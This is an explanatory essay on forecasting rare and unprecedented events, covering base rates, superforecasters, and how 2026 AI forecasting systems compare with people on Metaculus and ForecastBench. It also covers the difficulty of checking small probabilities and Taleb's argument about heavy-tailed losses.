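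A warning with a precision of 7.5% can still be worth acting on, because it raises the estimated risk from 1% to 7.5% and a diplomatic mission costs far less than a war. At that precision, acting on every warning is worthwhile if the expected benefit in a real case is more than about 13 times the cost of acting. Mueller and Rauh compared the costs of intervention and conflict, and estimated that intervening early would save money overall even if it were not very effective.

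In the 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge, Håvard Hegre and colleagues asked research teams to forecast the number of deaths in armed conflicts as a full probability distribution, scored mainly by CRPS. Teams submitted forecasts for months that had not yet happened, which rules out look-ahead leakage. But most deaths occur in wars that are already under way, so an average score mainly measures how well a model forecasts existing wars. Testing how well it forecasts new conflicts requires a separate score for countries that have been at peace, and there are few new outbreaks to score in any one year.

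A second source of evidence can make a weak warning much stronger. If another model with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first model's, the chance of an outbreak rises from 7.5% to 39%. A second model that uses the same newspapers as the first would add much less. An analyst with local contacts might be a better second check, because some of what they know never appears in the news.

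## Can people or language models put useful probabilities on events without precedent?

An analyst who knows a country well can give a probability for civil war there even if the country has never had one. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among those who doubted that unique events can have probabilities. Bayesian methods treat a probability as a degree of belief, so people can state one for an event such as Greece leaving the eurozone. One outcome can't show whether a 20% forecast was right, so researchers test calibration over a large set of forecasts, checking whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

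The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from experts in the 1980s. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts did barely better than random guessing. Tetlock later identified people who did much better, known as superforecasters, and his team won a four-year series of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence agencies. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the team's average Brier scores on more than 400 questions were 25–70% lower than those of the control group, rival teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with classified information. But the organizers chose questions whose outcomes seemed between 10% and 90% likely, so the tournaments did not test forecasts of rare events.

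### From comparison groups to a probability

Suppose a country's card payment network is about to replace its main software, and a forecaster has to estimate the chance of an outage longer than three days within a year. The network has run for 20 years without such an outage. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, that record rules out only yearly rates above about 14%.

The forecaster therefore looks for a base rate, which is how often such events happen in a comparable group of cases. Several groups are reasonable choices, and the forecaster can also split the event into steps. The table uses invented records.

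| Basis for the estimate | Record or calculation | Chance within a year | After bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card networks in similar countries | 4 outages in 800 network-years | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Other essential systems in the same country | 12 outages in 300 system-years | 4% | 20% |
| Card networks that were replacing their software | 3 outages in 50 cases | 6% | 28% |
| Three steps | 30% × 20% × 25% | 1.5% | 8% |
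| Average of the four | | 3% | 16% |

The choice of comparison group changes the estimate by a factor of 12. Few networks in the largest group were replacing their software. The networks that were replacing it are the most similar to the case being forecast, but they had only three outages, so their true outage rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

The three steps are a serious software failure (30%), a backup system failure (20%), and a repair that takes more than three days (25%). Each probability must assume the earlier steps have happened. The backup might fail in only 5% of ordinary tests, but a fault in the new software could disable both systems at once. A forecaster who used 5% would put the probability of all three steps at about 0.4% instead of 1.5%.

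Language models may find this kind of reasoning difficult. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, tested them about a year earlier. The institute is working on a new test.

Averaging the four estimates gives 3%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives 2.1% because it is less sensitive to the highest estimates. Either average reduces the effect of one badly chosen group, but neither can correct an error that all the estimates share.

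The last column shows each estimate after it is updated on news. Suppose regulators report that the new software has failed its tests, and that such reports precede 60% of long outages but also appear in 10% of cases without one. The report then multiplies the odds of a long outage by six. The forecaster still needs the right starting estimate, because the same report raises the lowest estimate to 2.9% and the highest to 28%.

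Skilled forecasters also have to recognize news that should barely change their forecasts. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung sharply towards expecting the US Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and chose this example, which illustrates the skill but doesn't show how often they get such cases right.

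### How AI forecasters work

Many AI forecasters follow similar steps. Metaculus, which runs forecasting tournaments, gives its own bots a summary of recent news and a standard set of instructions. These tell each bot to write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer, and then give a probability. They also tell it to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for most questions, but it could make a bot too slow to recognize the start of a crisis.

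Specialized systems do much more research. Cassi, a leading system, breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries for them, and filters the results for relevance and date. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model compares their reasoning to produce the final probability. The winner of Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament ran several searches in parallel and took screenshots of the web pages that would settle each question.

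de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, considers this research the main advantage of AI forecasters. For one question, a system from the company Preseen, with which he works, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He estimates that a language model can do a week of his research and analysis in half an hour. For an event without precedent, that speed allows a system to find and compare many more base rates than a person could.

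Developers can also train a model on questions whose answers are known. The model sees only information from before the outcome, gives a probability, and receives a reward based on a proper score such as the Brier score. Training then reinforces the reasoning that led to high rewards. This method risks look-ahead leakage. It also does little to make small probabilities accurate, because small errors in them barely affect the expected Brier score.

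### AI forecasters against people in 2026

AI forecasters now do about as well as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems compete on about fifty questions every season. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in spring 2026 and Preseen's system came third. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September. Luck has a large effect on the ranking because there are so few questions.

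Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments are a more careful comparison, because they combine the forecasts of ten professionals and compare them with the combined forecasts of the ten best bots. For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(b/h),

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to the actual outcome. The bots' average score was −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. In summer 2026 it was −0.26, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports. That is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked people and bots together.

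ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests many more AI systems. Its main score is the Brier Index, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* defines as

(1 − √Brier score) × 100.

Harford reported in October 2026 that superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special preparation just over 61. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always says 50% would score 50.

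However, the superforecasters' score comes from a single round in 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since then. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their method. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

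For events without precedent, a more serious problem is that half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and each of these questions includes a market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none were significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it.

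The institute's baseline models had a median score of 68.1 on these questions when they saw a market price and 51.5 when they did not, which is little better than always saying 50%. Copying the price they saw would have scored about 70.9. The leading systems are more complex than these baseline models, so they might lose less without a price. But a truly new kind of event may have no market, and if it does have one, the traders have no record of similar events to rely on either.

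### How few surprises the tests contain

ForecastBench divides its results by the source of the question and Metaculus by the type of answer, so neither reports results on rare events separately. The closest evidence comes from Dominus, who sorted 423,396 forecasts by the market price. Relative to the market, the average forecaster did worst on questions where the price implied a nearly certain outcome.

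About half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. Each of these questions has an unlikely outcome, but very few of those outcomes happen. A round has 250 market questions, so about 125 have prices this extreme. If their unlikely outcomes have an average chance of 2%, about two or three would happen per round.

Forecasters gain almost nothing on the Brier Index by giving rare events a small probability instead of zero. On questions with a true chance of 2%, a forecaster who always says 2% can expect an index of 86.0, compared with 85.9 for one who always says 0%.

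FutureEval's logarithmic score penalizes missed surprises much more, so the results depend heavily on them. Suppose the professionals put an event at 5% and the bots put it at 1%. If it doesn't happen, the bots gain about 4 points on the professionals, and if it does, they lose 161. The spring comparison had 99 questions, so one such surprise would have moved the average by 1.6 points, more than the professionals' lead.

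Alexander reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI had never solved one before, but a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was found with AI in November. Events with a 5% chance should happen about one time in 20, so this case alone doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. But according to Alexander, forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and repeated errors in the same direction are much stronger evidence. Base rates from earlier years are too low if progress is speeding up.

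### Checking a probability of 1%

The rule of three also shows why low probabilities are hard to check. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the usual 5% test only just rejects the forecasts as too high. Checking forecasts of 0.1% in the same way takes about 3,000 events.

Even with 300 questions, a test of a 1% forecast often misses a large error. If the true chance is 0.3%, there is a 59% chance that at least one event will happen, and the test will then not reject 1%. Forecasts that are too low are easier to detect. If the true chance is 3%, nine events should happen on average, and a one-sided test will reject 1% about 80% of the time. These figures assume that the questions are independent, so they don't apply to 300 questions about the effects of one possible war.

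Pooling forecasts from many people and subjects provides larger samples. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas. Good calibration across a whole platform therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on disasters.

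Consistency checks can find some errors before the outcomes are known. An outage of at least four days can't be more likely than one of at least three, and the chance of an outage within ten years can't be lower than the chance within one. Suppose the forecaster of the card network gives 3% for the first year and 4% for the first ten. That leaves only about a 1% chance for the other nine years, given no outage in the first. These forecasts could make sense if nearly all the risk comes from the new software. If the risk were 3% every year, the ten-year chance would be about 26%.

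These checks suit language models, which can answer hundreds of linked questions at little expense. De Neufville notes that AI forecasters still sometimes misapply probability. But a model can pass every check and still be inaccurate, for example by giving every disaster a 0% chance.

Researchers can also compare long-term forecasts with related ones that resolve sooner. In 2022, Tetlock and colleagues described a planned series of studies, led by Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Tetlock, in which superforecasters and subject experts would estimate both short- and long-term indicators of existential risk. A good record on the short-term indicators would be a reason to give someone's long-term estimates more weight, but only if the same skill applies to both.

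### Probabilities and the size of losses

Nassim Nicholas Taleb and several co-authors argue that yes-or-no forecasts are the wrong tool for disasters, however accurate they are. Let X be the loss, K a threshold, and Pₖ the chance that X exceeds K. The expected loss from events above the threshold is

Gₖ = K Pₖ + ∫ₖ^∞ Pₓ dx.

The first term treats every such loss as if it were exactly K, and the integral adds the amount by which losses exceed K. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, point out that the integral can be much larger than the first term when the tail is heavy. If losses above K follow a power law with a tail index γ below 1, the formula simplifies to

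Gₖ = K Pₖ / (1 − γ).

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a pandemic will kill more than a million people in a given year. The first term of the formula is then 10,000 expected deaths. The total is about 14,000 with a tail index of 0.3 and 50,000 with an index of 0.8, although the yes-or-no forecast is 1% in both cases. With an index of 1 or above, the formula gives an infinite expected loss.

Taleb and colleagues put pandemics and wars in this last group. The world's population limits the number of deaths, but the largest events still dominate the expected loss. With a tail index of 1.5, each tenfold increase in size adds about twice as much to the expected loss as the previous one. Small errors in probability also matter more, because an event with a tenth of the probability is about 32 times as large. A forecaster who can't tell 1% from 0.1% therefore has little idea how large a disaster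 to prepare for.

A good record of yes-or-no forecasts can hide the risk of large losses. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argues that under some distributions such a record is likely to indicate poor real-world results. For example, a trader who earns 1 in each of 99 months and loses 200 in the next has been right 99% of the time but has lost 101 overall. Taleb and colleagues conclude that societies should prepare for pandemics by studying the whole distribution of possible losses, particularly its tail, instead of relying on forecasting tournaments. They also doubt that refining the estimated chance of a conflict from 15% to 17% would help a military planner.

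Tetlock and colleagues, replying in 2022 to an earlier version of this criticism, say that their tournaments were never meant to estimate tails. They see better probability estimates as compatible with preparing for disasters. Governments can't prepare fully for every imaginable disaster, and choosing among them requires at least an implicit judgment of how likely each one is. Without such judgments, they argue, anyone with a frightening enough story could block a technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. They ask what a prudent US president would have done in late 2019 if early warnings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

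They use approximate curves based on earlier tournaments to illustrate the value of accuracy. To catch half of all real threats, ordinary forecasters would raise false alarms in 31% of the cases where there was no threat, and superforecasters in 16%. If that skill carried over to threats with a base rate of 1%, 1.6% of ordinary forecasters' alarms would be correct, compared with 3.1% of superforecasters' alarms. This would halve the cost of responding to false alarms, but nearly all alarms would still be false.

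Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events get rarer, but they say nobody knows how quickly. Their evidence is strong for questions with probabilities between 10% and 90%, but they have none for tail risks. The AI results of 2026 don't provide that evidence either, because they include so few surprises.

Taleb's algebra correctly shows that the probability of crossing a threshold, Pₖ, isn't enough to determine the expected loss. The probability can still be useful, because doubling it doubles the expected loss when the tail index is below 1 and stays the same. But the tail index has to be estimated from a few past disasters. Taleb and colleagues also offer no evidence on how well forecasters estimate small probabilities.

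Forecasters could also combine the two approaches, because the integral consists entirely of yes-or-no probabilities at higher and higher thresholds. Instead of answering a single question, they can estimate the chances of more than one million, ten million and a hundred million deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add a related format, quantile questions, to ForecastBench in autumn 2026. For heavy tails, though, much of the expected loss lies above the highest threshold at which forecasts can be checked against any record.

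How accurate a probability has to be depends on what preparation costs. Suppose a second backup for the card network would prevent a loss of 400 million dollars from a long outage. If the backup costs one million a year, it is worth buying whenever the annual chance of such an outage is above 0.25%. All four estimates in the earlier example are higher than that, so the choice of comparison group doesn't affect the decision. If the backup costs 12 million a year, the chance has to be above 3%. It is then worth buying according to the estimates based on other essential systems and on networks replacing their software, but not according to those based on similar countries and the three-step calculation.
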